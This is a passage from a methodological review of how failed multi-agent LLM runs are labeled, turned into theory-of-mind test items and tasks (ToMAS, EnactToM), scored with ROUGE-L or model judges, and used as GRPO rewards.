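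The true loss may be smaller because a trace needs only one of the six FC2 labels to enter the pool, so a run with several failures has several chances to get in. But the missed failures are unlikely to be a random sample. An ignored request is visible as two messages that don't fit together, while a fact that an agent never mentions doesn't appear in the conversation at all. If o1 misses unmentioned facts more often than ignored requests, the benchmark will have too few cases where an agent should have noticed what its partner didn't know.

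False FC2 labels do less damage because the second reader can reject them, but they still distort the count. At a precision of 0.83, about 40 of the 242 coded traces might contain no FC2 failure. Some of the 146 NOT CONVERTIBLE traces may therefore be labeling errors rather than real failures that are hard to turn into questions.

Errors in the second layer matter more because suitable traces are rare. Suppose the rater who recognises 90% of suitable traces also wrongly accepts 5% of unsuitable ones. If this rater accepted 39 of the 242 traces, about 27% of those 39 would not belong in the benchmark.

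The ToMAS trial can't rule out raters like this. Two such raters, making mistakes independently, would agree about CLEAN on 89% of the 242 traces, a kappa of about 0.61. On ten traces like those in the trial, they would agree on all ten about a quarter of the time.

The calculation assumes that errors in the two layers are unrelated, but a misleading trace may cause the same error in both, and the second layer would then not correct it. If a Supervisor's reply appears to ignore a request, both o1 and a human rater may read it that way, even if the Supervisor was following a sensible plan.

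### Which agent and which step

Studies that ask raters to find the cause of a failure usually report lower agreement than the ToMAS trial. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a benchmark with 220 failed runs from three systems. Annotators read each run and named the component responsible and the step where the failure became inevitable. Before the annotators discussed their answers, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step.

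The step is probably harder because a run may have dozens of steps but only a few components, and two raters who disagree about the step can still blame the same agent. Under this benchmark's rules, raters also have to decide what each agent was responsible for, which is part of what this reference calls partner state. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent that was supposed to check it lets it through, raters should blame the checker.

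The two alphas are less certain than they look because the paper does not report how many traces had labels from two or more people. Alpha requires some such traces, but the paper says its three annotators divided the traces evenly in the first round.

Chen and colleagues also show that raters need to see what the agents saw. They compared a model's labels with the final human labels. With only the agents' outputs, the model named the same component in 54% of runs and the same step in 17%. When it could also read the agents' inputs and a description of the system, the figures rose to 66% and 30%. They judged that at least 21% of failures in the Who&When dataset, which records only outputs, could not be reliably traced to a cause. Raters of the MAST traces face a similar problem, because those logs contain the agents' messages but not their full prompts.

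Luan and colleagues' three annotators could choose more than one of four broad symptoms for each failure. Fleiss' kappa for the exact set of symptoms was 0.574, and all three annotators chose the same set in 52% of cases. All three picked the same starting point for the failure in 74% of cases. They agreed on all four of the set of symptoms, the main symptom, the starting point and its type in only 39%.

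Annotators agreed least about repeated or stalled progress, with a kappa of 0.374. Kappas for the other three symptoms ranged from 0.69 to 0.72. One of those three is a mismatch between what an agent planned, did and achieved, which resembles MAST's reasoning-action mismatch. Annotators therefore agreed more on a label that involves an agent's thinking than on whether a run was still making progress. Although repetition is visible in the log, they apparently lacked a shared rule for when a second search or another attempt stops being reasonable. The researchers later wrote one.

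### What was shared and what was understood

*Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (Teymoorianfard, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison, because the same judges labeled both the flow of information and the quality of the reasoning. In the study, teams of simulated robots decided whether an action was safe. In one kitchen task, the first robot knows that Bob reacts to cow's-milk cheese, the second is holding some deep-yellow cheese, and the third knows that cheese of this color comes from cow's milk. Unless they combine these facts, they will serve Bob a sandwich with the cheese in it.

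Two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 luna, labeled what had gone wrong in 360 runs. Two people did the same for 12 of those runs.

| Label | Raw agreement, model judges | Kappa, model judges | Kappa, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A needed fact was never shared | 93% | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| It was shared too late | 93% | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| It was shared but ignored | 94% | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| It was disputed and dropped | 97% | 0.50 | 0.66 |
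| A misread image drove the decision | 93% | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| An invented claim drove the decision | 94% | 0.25 | not defined |
| The team had the facts but reasoned wrongly | 80% | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Teymoorianfard and colleagues describe agreement on the main labels about information as high, which is true of raw agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is more modest because most of these failures are uncommon, so two judges would often agree by chance that a failure is absent. Chance would produce about 82% agreement for "never shared" and about 76% for "wrong reasoning". The judges' 80% agreement on "wrong reasoning" is therefore only slightly better than chance.

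The people's kappas are higher than the models' on every label that has both figures, although their raw agreement on "wrong reasoning" was lower, at 75%. With only 12 runs, one or two different answers could change the people's figures a lot. The people have no kappa for invented claims because neither of them used that label.

The label closest to the second ToMAS criterion, under which an agent acts without taking proper account of its partner, is "shared but ignored". The model judges' kappa for this label was 0.48. The judges also had an advantage over anyone reading public traces, because the designers of these tasks had planted the important facts and knew which robot held each one. A reader of a MetaGPT log first has to work out which facts mattered.

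### What this suggests about mental states

None of these studies asked raters what an agent believed, so the evidence about mental-state labels is indirect. Agreement tends to be higher when the log contains the answer, such as which type of event began a failure or whether a fact was shared too late. It tends to be lower when raters must decide why something happened or what would have happened otherwise. The very low figures for "drove the decision" and "reasoned wrongly" fit this pattern. The trouble with stalled progress shows that a vague threshold can also make a label unreliable, even when the label doesn't describe a mental state.

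Raters could therefore find it easy or hard to agree on a label for a partner's state. If the Spotify agent has written that it needs an access token, almost every rater will agree on what it needs. They may still disagree about whether the Supervisor overlooked that request, or about whether the Coder in the cron case held a false belief or made a slip.

Benchmark designers can raise agreement by keeping only the cases where a partner states its needs outright, but those cases leave little to infer. Raters are likely to agree least on the cases that best test theory of mind. The high agreement in the ToMAS trial may be partly genuine, because the criteria favour traces with explicit evidence.

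One way around the problem is to break the mental-state question into questions about the record. A study could ask whether the username format was in the Phone Agent's context and whether any message to the Supervisor had included it, instead of asking whether the Phone Agent considered what the Supervisor knew. Raters should agree on those answers far more often, provided they can see the agents' prompts. The researchers can then apply a rule that they state openly, such as treating an agent as ignorant of any fact that has never been in its context, though the rule may be wrong in some cases.

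### When model judges resemble each other

Using two models instead of two people makes it cheap to label hundreds of traces. But if the models were trained on similar data with similar methods, they may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement between two independent labelers.

Shen and colleagues asked models to name the first mistake in 57 runs of a single coding agent. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer for 52 of the runs. Among pairs of main judges from different generations, GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed most often, on 21 runs. Sol, GPT-5.5 and o3 all gave the same answer for only three runs. The pattern was similar for a second coding agent, where the two GPT-6 judges agreed on 57 of 70 runs.

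However, a shared model name doesn't reliably predict which judges will agree. The small model GPT-6 Luna matched GPT-5.5 on 24 runs but GPT-6 Sol on only 14. Shen and colleagues conclude that agreement depends on a judge's style of labeling rather than its model family. Sol and Astra tend to pick an early step where the agent states a wrong diagnosis, while GPT-5.5 and o3 more often pick a later step. All of these judges are OpenAI models, so the comparison can't show how models from different companies would differ.

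Some of the gap also comes from judges answering inconsistently, since a judge that often changes its answer can't match another judge closely, whatever their histories. When the researchers asked each judge the same question three times about each of 20 runs, Astra gave the same answer every time for 19 runs, Sol for 15, GPT-5.5 for six and o3 for five.

The robot study avoids part of the problem by using judges from Google and OpenAI. Their low agreement on "wrong reasoning" may be a more accurate figure than two versions of the same model would have produced. But both judges also powered some of the robot teams, so each sometimes judged teams made up of its own copies. The study averages the two judges' labels, which would reduce any bias towards those teams but not eliminate it.

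### Agreement without accuracy

High agreement between judges is weak evidence that their labels are correct. Sol and Astra agreed with each other on more than 90% of the runs, but for most of the failures they agreed on a step where the coding agent's chance of success had not measurably fallen. In the reruns by Shen and colleagues, described in the previous section, this was true of 30 of the 46 steps that each model named. Only three of each model's answers identified the decisive step.

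The researchers had also mixed in ten successful runs without telling the judges. Sol and Astra each reported a mistake in eight of them. These reports aren't necessarily wrong, since a successful run can contain a mistake, but the two models would have looked highly reliable in a study that included only failures.

A human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5, who worked from pages that hid each run's outcome, were less inclined to report mistakes. The human reported a mistake in one successful run, and Claude reported none. They agreed with each other on 15 of 30 failed runs, more often than either agreed with any other judge. However, when the steps they blamed were tested, the chance of success did not drop at 5 of the human's 10 steps and 9 of Claude's 12.

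A benchmark that treats one group's labels as the truth will reward judges who label the same way. Shen and colleagues ranked several methods for locating failures by how well they agreed with other judges, and separately by how much of the measured loss lay within one step of their answer. GPT-6 Luna came first for agreement but fourth for measured loss. Sol and Astra captured the most loss, but still only 16%, compared with 4% for a step picked at random.

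Annotators can also agree on a label and be overruled. In the study by Luan and colleagues, a fourth annotator reviewed all the evidence and made the final decision, removing 16 "broken constraint" labels that all three of the others had given and adding 123 labels, mostly for stalled progress, that none of them had. In 19% of the runs, the final annotation didn't fully match any of the three originals. Nobody measured the fourth annotator's reliability, so it is unclear whether the fourth annotator or the other three were wrong about those labels.

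In ToMAS, two raters could agree that the Supervisor ignored the Spotify agent's request and both be wrong about its plan. Only an experiment such as the disclosure check could reveal that mistake. Low agreement is still informative, because if two raters give incompatible explanations of the same failure, at least one is wrong.

### What a sound study needs

The raters should not have written the criteria, and they should work without seeing each other's codes. Researchers should report agreement from before any discussion, as Luan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did. The materials should hide how the run ended unless the code depends on it. If models do the labeling, choosing judges from different developers helps, but researchers should also check how similarly the judges label and how often each one gives the same label when asked again.

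A larger sample matters most for the rare codes. If 16% of traces are CLEAN and the true kappa is 0.8, measuring kappa to within 0.1 takes about 270 traces, so a second rater would have to code nearly the whole ToMAS pool. It would take less work to mix the 39 CLEAN traces with 39 rejected ones and give them to someone who doesn't know which is which. That would measure kappa to within about 0.13, although the researchers would have to adjust the result for how rare CLEAN traces are in the pool. The sample should include some traces without an FC2 label, because only they can show how many good cases the first layer missed.

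A study should report agreement for each code as well as an overall kappa, along with how often raters used each code and an uncertainty interval. Luan and colleagues did this, so readers can see that agreement was weak in one category despite the overall figure. For ToMAS, the most useful figure would be agreement on CLEAN versus everything else, excluding the easy AG2 traces.

Finally, the raters need to agree on the reference answer, because if it is wrong, good answers are marked as errors and bad ones can be rewarded in training. A second person could answer the question without seeing the reference, using only the shortened context, which leaves out everything after the mistake. A third could then judge whether the two answers name the same partner state and next action. If they don't, either the question is unclear or the reference depends on something its author learned from later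 in the trace. Ishfaq and Melo have published the contexts, questions, reference answers and reasons for all 28 held-out items, so anyone could run this check.

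## Turning a failure into a test item or a new task

Once raters have picked out a suitable failure, a benchmark designer can use it to write a question or a new task. Ishfaq and Melo take a moment from the trace of a real run and ask a model a question about it. In *EnactToM*, a coding agent reads tasks that models have failed and writes new ones for other models to carry out. A question requires only text and someone to check the answers, while a new task requires a simulator but lets the designer score what the agents do.

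### Cutting a question out of a trace

An item by Ishfaq and Melo gives the model the task, the agents' roles, and the messages and visible tool outputs from before the mistaken action. It leaves out the failure label and any later turns because either could reveal the answer.

The remaining text can still reveal the answer. MAST traces run to thousands of lines, but Ishfaq and Melo limited each training prompt to 512 tokens, roughly 400 words, which is enough for very little of a typical run. If the Spotify agent's request is one of only three messages left, the model can hardly miss it, whereas the Supervisor had to notice it among everything else in the run. A trace also combines what all the agents wrote, so a context copied from it may include messages that the acting agent never received.

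After shortening a trace, a designer can run the shortened version to check that it still produces the failure. *VERSE* (2026) shortened the traces of single coding agents, replayed the steps it had kept and let the agent finish on its own. It accepted a shortened trace only if the agent failed the same tests as in the original. For a coordination item, the designer could give the shortened context to the original model several times. If the model no longer overlooks its partner, the shortening has removed the cause of the mistake or made the answer too obvious.

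A test item or new task built from a failure should make the model repeat the same mistake, because different failures are easy to produce. Five of the 235 shortened failures that *VERSE* accepted contained none of the agent's own edits, so they did not depend on anything the agent had changed.

The wording of the question determines what the item tests. A question about the partner's knowledge tests only literal theory of mind, while one about the action comes closer to testing functional theory of mind but still hints that there is something to notice. The question in the Spotify item is what the Supervisor should provide "instead", which reveals that the Supervisor was about to provide the wrong thing. A stricter test would give the model the Supervisor's prompt and let it write the next message, without asking a question. This would be harder to score because the model could write anything.

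The cron case shows how hindsight can shape a reference answer. The person writing the answer knows that the hour field was wrong, so checking the format first seems obvious. A Tester without that knowledge might reasonably start by checking that the scheduler is running or that the script exists.

There may also be several good answers. The Supervisor could fetch a token, tell the Spotify agent how to get one, or ask what kind it needs. Grading against a single reference answer could mark two of these as wrong. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving each question a list of correct answers. This would help here if someone can think of all the good answers in advance.

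### Scoring by shared words

To score an answer, Ishfaq and Melo use ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words it shares with the reference. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced it to compare automatic summaries with human-written ones. It depends on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Other words may come in between. If the answer $A$ has $m$ words, the reference $R$ has $n$, and their longest common subsequence has $L$ words, then

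$$\text{precision}=\frac{L}{m},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{L}{n},\qquad \text{ROUGE-L F1}=\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Suppose the reference is "The Supervisor should provide the token, not the account password", and a model answers "The Supervisor should provide the account password, not the token". Both sentences have ten words. The longest series they share is "the Supervisor should provide the account password", which has seven, so the score is $14/20=0.7$. (The comma makes no difference, because the usual software replaces punctuation with spaces, as the documentation for TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score* explains.)

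| Answer | Correct? | Words | Shared with the reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Supervisor should provide the account password, not the token. | No | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| The token. | Yes | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Send Spotify the access token it asked for. | Yes | 8 | 2 | 0.22 |

The wrong answer scores at least twice as high as either correct one. With any pass mark between 0.33 and 0.70, including the 0.4 that Ishfaq and Melo used for their held-out items, the wrong answer would pass and both correct ones would fail.

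Word overlap works better when answers are short facts. In *ListQA* (2026), people graded 3,313 entries in model-generated lists. A simpler version of ROUGE, which ignores word order, matched their grades on 89.3% of entries (kappa 0.735). A model judge did only slightly better, at 92.8% (kappa 0.793).

Another comparison was far less favourable. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) used ROUGE-L with a pass mark of 0.3 to find false answers to factual questions. ROUGE-L's agreement with human graders was 0.142, compared with 0.723 for a model judge. These appear to be chance-corrected scores like kappa. The gap is larger than usual because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed. They also found that repeating an answer could change its ROUGE score.

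Answers about partner state are probably closer to the bad case. Their meaning depends on which agent knows or needs what, and swapping two names or adding "not" can reverse it with almost no change in wording.

### Judges and executed actions

A person can recognise the right answer in any wording, but grading by hand is slow, and graders disagree. The three annotators in *The Illusion of Progress* agreed with a kappa of 0.799, although they only had to decide whether answers to factual questions were correct.

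A model judge is much cheaper, but its reliability depends heavily on whether it sees the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, where software can check the answers. They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which is similar to kappa. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference and 0.98 when it only had to compare them with one. Even a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 0.97 when comparing answers with a reference.

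This suggests that a model judge given the reference answer would work much better for ToMAS than ROUGE-L. But mathematical answers are easier to compare than descriptions of what an agent should do, and a judge that relies on a mistaken reference will reproduce the reference's mistakes.

A judge may also overlook a small change that reverses the meaning. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) introduced increasing numbers of factual errors into answers and measured how well each scoring method tracked them. Asking a model for an overall judgement worked less well than explicit procedures, such as splitting an answer into sentences and checking each one. For the Spotify item, a judge could check separately which credential the answer says the partner needs and which one it tells the Supervisor to send.

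Multiple choice would avoid the problem of wording, but a model can sometimes pick the right option without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to do this, and it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions where guessing gives about 10%. Wrong options often differ from right ones in some recognisable way, especially when a language model has written them.

Scoring the actions that agents execute requires no reference wording for their messages. If the Supervisor sends a message and the Spotify agent then plays the right song, the team has succeeded, whatever the message was. This method accepts every approach that works, including ones the designer never thought of. But the score depends on the whole team's result, so a good message can fail because a partner mishandles it, and a lucky guess counts as much as good reasoning.

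Ishfaq and Melo considered comparing their training items with those from *EnactToM* but decided against it. The hard items in *EnactToM* require answers in a formal notation, and converting those answers to ordinary sentences would have added another difference between the conditions.

### Goals about knowledge

*EnactToM* contains 300 tasks in simulated houses, mostly for three agents. Half are fully cooperative, and the other half also give agents private objectives. In every task, some agents can't enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages. In more than half, they can message only certain partners.

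The researchers write goals in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and add an operator for knowledge. $K_B(\varphi)$ means that agent B knows fact $\varphi$, either because B has observed it or because someone has told B. These operators can be nested:

$$K_A\big(K_B(\text{the fridge is open})\big)$$

This means that A knows that B knows the fridge is open. A goal's depth is the number of nested operators it contains. The benchmark has 112 tasks of depth one, 79 of depth two and 109 of depth three.

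The paper also explains how a planning program can check such a goal. It turns each piece of knowledge into an ordinary true-or-false fact and adds two kinds of artificial action: "observe", which gives an agent knowledge of something it can see, and "inform", which passes knowledge to another agent and uses up one message. In the paper's example, agent 1 puts a bowl on a table, sees it there and tells agent 0. It then uses a second message to tell agent 0 that it knows where the bowl is. If the planner finds a sequence of actions that achieves every goal, the task is solvable in principle.

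People would hardly need the second message, because anyone who reports where a bowl is clearly knows where it is. So greater depth doesn't always mean harder reasoning. The researchers checked 50 tasks by hand and judged the stated depth valid in 49, meaning that the outermost agent could not simply go and look. In 16 of those 49, one direct message was enough.

The knowledge goals also do not count towards success. A team solves a task when the objects end up in the right places, and these positions determine the functional score. The knowledge operators only supply questions that the agents answer after the run, such as what agent 2 would report about a certain cabinet. The answers determine the literal score.

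### How the coding agent writes a task

The coding agent receives a house, a blank template and a sample of existing tasks. It then works as follows:

1. It writes the formal goal first. From this it derives a shared description and private "secrets" for each agent, such as which cabinet to use or which room is off limits.
2. Software checks that the goal is well formed and has the requested depth, and two language models judge the task's quality.
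3. A simulated team tries the task with everyone's secrets revealed.
4. The coding agent revises the task until it passes, and then submits it.

The goal exists before anyone runs the task, so the hindsight problem with ToMAS reference answers does not arise. The coding agent also may not put a plan into the secrets, because the agents could then succeed just by following instructions. For example, it may tell an agent that it can't enter the hallway, but not that it should wait for a partner's report and pass it on.

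The judges, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.2, score each task from 0 to 1 on eight criteria, including whether every agent is necessary. To pass, a task must average at least 0.65 from each judge, with no score below 0.5. The researchers use both judges because GPT-5.2 often overlooked secrets that gave away the plan, while Kimi-K2.5 accepted restrictions that made no difference to the task.

Relaxing the rule about secrets so that they could include instructions on whom to tell and what to tell them raised the average success rate from 26.7% to 43.5%. This suggests that working these things out is part of the difficulty. Most runs still failed under the relaxed rule, so agents probably had other problems as well.

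Failures enter the process through the sample of existing tasks used as examples. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2 had already tried the tasks in the pool, and tasks they had failed made up 80% of the examples for the standard half of the benchmark and 90% for the hard half. As harder tasks enter the pool, they can become examples for the next round. The process is selective and fairly cheap, at about $9.70 for each task the researchers kept.

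### The full-information run

A team can also fail because an object is out of reach or an agent can't open a drawer. The run with all secrets revealed is meant to exclude such tasks. Without it, 51% of the generated tasks were unsolvable even with full information, so about half of the apparent coordination problems would have had another cause. This is a strong argument for running the same check on any benchmark built from failures.

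The run works like the disclosure check described earlier, but it reveals everything to the whole team at once. Agents therefore no longer have to realise what a partner lacks, choose whom to tell, or fit the message into a small budget. A difference between the two conditions shows that private information makes the task harder, but not that agents misjudged one another.

It also matters which model passes the check, because a task that one model can solve with full information may still be physically too difficult for another. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark needs to separate the two kinds of skill better for weaker models. One way to do this would be to also run each evaluated model on the same tasks with full information and report both scores.

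### What the seven models did

Each model attempted every task three times, with twice as many turns and messages as the full-information run had. The table shows the average success of a single attempt:

| Model | Functional, standard | Functional, hard | Literal, standard | Literal, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 6.7% | 27.5% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 4.2% | 27.5% | 42.5% |
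| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 3.3% | 17.5% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 5.0% | 34.2% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.0% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 3.3% | 21.7% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.5% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 36.7% |
| Average | 18.7% | 5.2% | 19.1% | 45.0% |

None of the seven models solved any hard task in all three attempts. The paper compares this 0% with the 45.0% average on belief questions, but the 45.0% is for single attempts. The gap between hard tasks and belief questions is large on either measure, at 5.2% against 45.0% for single attempts and 0% against about 16% when all three attempts must succeed.

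The few successes on hard tasks look like luck. The percentages work out to 44 successful runs across all the models, spread over 42 combinations of model and task, only two of which succeeded twice. This is almost exactly what one would expect if every run had a 5% chance of success, whatever the model or task. A lucky guess is often possible because an agent that doesn't know which cabinet to use can try one.

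Running the tasks with messaging turned off would show how often guessing works. The coding agent is instructed to consider whether the team could succeed without communicating, but a simulated run would be stronger evidence.

### What the audit found

The researchers also read 40 failed runs and attributed 37 to breakdowns in coordinating knowledge. In one, the picture-frame task described earlier, only agent 0 knew the right cabinet. It spent the first 15 turns on other work, while agent 1 guessed a cabinet and told agent 2 to put the frame there. When agent 0 sent its message in turn 16, the frame was already in the wrong place. In another run, the only agent that knew the right table could message just one partner. It tried twice to reach someone else and used its one successful message to mention a chest.

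These are convincing examples, but the total of 37 includes some doubtful ones. In eight failures, an agent completed an action but never told the partner who was supposed to know about it. Knowledge goals don't count towards success, so this omission can make a task fail only if a partner needed the information for a physical action. In one of the eight, an agent opened a fridge and didn't mention it, but the team was still looking for a bottle shortly before the end, which may be why it failed.

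Another group of failures involves private objectives. The paper says these don't directly conflict with the shared goal, but in one of its examples the team needs a fridge open and one agent's private goal is to have it closed. That agent announces it will close the fridge and does so. It may have understood its partners perfectly and followed its instructions. Counting this as a theory-of-mind failure requires an argument about what a more strategic agent would have done.

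### Why do belief scores rise on harder tasks?

The average score on belief questions, which test literal theory of mind, rises from 19.1% on the standard tasks to 45.0% on the hard ones, while functional scores fall. On the standard tasks, the literal and functional averages are about the same, and both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering. The gap between literal and functional theory of mind therefore appears only on the hard tasks.

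Missing data explains part of the rise. Kimi-K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 did not complete all their runs, and the researchers counted the missing attempts as failures. That scoring could explain DeepSeek-V3.2's 0.0% on the standard questions. But the other four models also improved, from an average of 26.7% to 50.6%.

The questions may also have become easier. Each task supplies its own questions, so the two sets differ. When a team fails, the correct answer may more often be that a partner doesn't know something or that an object hasn't moved, and a model could give that answer by default. If so, some of the rise would be a side effect of the lower functional scores. A fair comparison would ask the same number and kind of questions in both halves and report the score a model would get by always answering "unknown".

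### Forty tasks instead of 150

Each half of the benchmark has 150 tasks, but the published scores seem to come from about 40 of them. The standard error of a success rate $p$ over $n$ attempts is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Gemini Pro's functional score on the standard tasks is 39.2%, with a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{0.392\times 0.608}{0.045^2}\approx 118$$

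This is close to 120 attempts, or three at each of 40 tasks. With 150 tasks, there would have been 450 attempts and a standard error of 2.3 points. Every overall percentage for tasks solved at least once is also a multiple of 2.5, as it would be with 40 tasks, and the separate scores match 22 cooperative and 18 mixed tasks. The paper says the results come from "matched" subsets, which is consistent with this.

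The smaller number makes the results less precise but doesn't overturn them. With 40 tasks and no reliable successes, a model's true rate could be as high as about 7%. The published standard errors are probably also too small, because three attempts at the same task are not independent. The belief scores still rise by far more than chance would explain, but the small differences between models on the hard tasks mean very little.

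### Selection against the models that supplied the seeds

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, two of the three models whose failures shaped the new tasks, are also among the seven that the researchers evaluated, so the tasks could be unusually hard for them. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found this problem in a different setting, after filtering test questions against one model and then evaluating several. Filtering against a stronger model lowered all the models' scores, and a test could be unfairly hard for models built on the same base as the one used for filtering. On two of the filtered tests, all the models scored between 35 and 45%, so a few answers could change their ranking.

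The rankings in *EnactToM* changed similarly. On the hard tasks, all seven models scored between 3.3% and 8.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from last place on the standard tasks to first on the hard ones, while Gemini Flash fell from first to fifth. The results show no clear sign of unfairness to the seed models, because DeepSeek-V3.2 did best and GPT-5.4 tied for last. But with so few successes, even a substantial disadvantage would be hard to detect.

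The low scores are also partly a result of how the tasks were selected. According to the paper's appendix, the coding agent could normally submit a task only if the target model failed it with private information and solved it with full information. The scores therefore show that the method can find tasks that models fail, but not how often models would fail in ordinary teamwork. Estimating that rate would require a sample of tasks that weren't chosen for difficulty.

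*EnactToM*'s 0% result may also no longer hold. The version presented at ICML in 2026 reports the same headline results for seven models, none of them among today's strongest. Other kinds of tests give mixed results for newer models. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports that they remain behind people at tracking beliefs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 19 of the difficult scheduling cases described earlier.

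### Does a new task repeat the old failure?

A coding agent that writes a new task after seeing a failed one may copy its theme, restrictions or layout without copying what caused the failure. *EnactToM* checks that new tasks are solvable and hard, but not that they are hard for the same reason as their seed tasks.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an explanation of a failure is right, although only for single agents. A model first explains the failure and states the condition that supposedly triggered it. A coding agent then builds "sibling" tasks that keep this condition but change the subject, the data or the output format. For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved its report, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the result. If the explanation is right, the agent should tend to make the same mistake on the sibling tasks.

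Most explanations did not reliably predict the agent's mistakes in sibling tasks. Of the 119 that reached this stage, 25 had fewer than three usable sibling tasks. Among the other 94, the mistake never recurred for 48, recurred in some siblings for 26, and recurred in at least two thirds of them for 20. Some of the 48 may still be correct, since a sibling can be easier than the original in other ways, and the model that compared the mistakes may have misjudged whether they were the same. But a plausible explanation of a single failure is evidently a poor guide to what an agent will do in other tasks. This is also a problem for ToMAS, where each item rests on one interpretation of one run.

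New tasks can also have faults that running them doesn't reveal. Huang and colleagues first checked that a reference solution passed each task and that doing nothing failed it, which eliminated 349 of 1,451 drafts. A model then read the remaining drafts and rejected another 638. The most common fault it found, in 565 drafts, was that an agent could pass without doing the intended work. In 51, the environment revealed the solution.

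The same approach would suit teams. Suppose an agent fails because it delays passing on a fact that only it knows. A designer could build sibling tasks in a kitchen, an office and a software project where only one agent knows the decisive fact, along with a matching set where its partner already knows it too. An agent with this weakness should fail mainly in the first set, and in all three settings.

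## Turning a failure into a reward

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn a reward. A test item already has a prompt and a rule for scoring any answer, which is most of what this training needs. Ishfaq and Melo used their 39 items this way, but the training left their model practically unchanged. The direct cause was one badly chosen setting, though the reward also had problems.

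### How GRPO learns from scores

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares several answers to the same prompt. One training step works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. The scoring rule gives each answer a reward, $r_i$.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the answer's advantage.
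4. The program adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which describes the software that Ishfaq and Melo used, gives the formula for the third step:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. If the standard deviation divides by the number of answers, it is

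$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2+3\times 0.25^2}{4}}\approx 0.43$$

The successful answer has an advantage of about 1.73, and each of the others has about −0.58. (Some programs divide by three instead of four, which gives 1.5 and −0.5.)

If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. When each answer has an independent chance $p$ of success, the probability that a group of $K$ answers has equal rewards is

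$$p^K+(1-p)^K$$

In a group of four attempts, the chance that all succeed or all fail is about 81% when the success rate is 5%, and 12.5% when it is 50%. With one group per step, a model would learn from about 37 mixed groups in 200 steps in the first case and 175 in the second. Hard benchmark items can therefore be nearly useless for training. For example, models succeeded in about 5% of attempts at the hard tasks in *EnactToM*.

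*Co-RL* (2026) derives how strongly a group pushes the model towards the right answer when $C$ of its $K$ answers are right:

$$\frac{\sqrt{C(K-C)}}{K}$$

In a group of four, this is 0.43 for one success and 0.5 for two, so a single success counts for almost as much as two. This happens because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages when rewards barely differ. Hugging Face warns that this step may bias training according to question difficulty, and lets users turn it off.

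Swift, another training library, logs the share of answers that belong to groups with equal rewards, so developers can monitor the problem. Software such as NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* also offers dynamic sampling, which keeps only the prompts whose answers receive different rewards. Ishfaq and Melo decided against this because they feared losing more of an already small training signal. But groups with equal rewards contain no such signal, so replacing them would mainly have taken more computing time to generate answers.

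### The ToMAS training run

Ishfaq and Melo trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is small enough for a single modest graphics processor. They did two runs of 200 steps each, with different random seeds. At each step the model generated four answers to one item, so each run produced 800 answers and each of the 39 items came up about five times.

For comparison, they trained the same model on 39 questions from LLM-Coordination, an existing benchmark based on cooperative games such as Overcooked and Hanabi. Both runs used the same kind of reward and the same number of steps. The baseline was an untrained copy of the model.

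An answer earned a reward of 1 if its ROUGE-L score, which measures wording shared with the reference answer, was above 0.2, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the threshold this low because short answers rarely share many words with the reference, and higher thresholds left almost no rewards to learn from.

With a pass mark of 0.2, all three sample answers about the Spotify agent in the previous section would pass, including the wrong one, so the model would learn nothing from comparing them. A pass mark of 0.4 would be worse, because GRPO would make the model more likely to give the wrong answer.

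The researchers then tested all five copies on the 28 held-out items, with a pass mark of 0.4. Each copy always chose its most likely next word, so chance could not make their answers differ. All five passed the same two items and gave identical answers to each.

Even those two passes are weak evidence of reasoning about a partner. One answer, which scored 0.404, reports what another agent had learned about two house sales. It dates the sales to December 2022 and August 2023, but then says the acting agent should report "which 2022 sale was higher". The other answer concerns the densities of honey and mayonnaise. Ishfaq and Melo acknowledge that both answers passed because of their phrasing and that nobody verified their claims about the partner.

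### Why the model barely changed

The researchers did not retrain the model's own weights. They used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights fixed and add a small trainable correction to some of the model's weight matrices:
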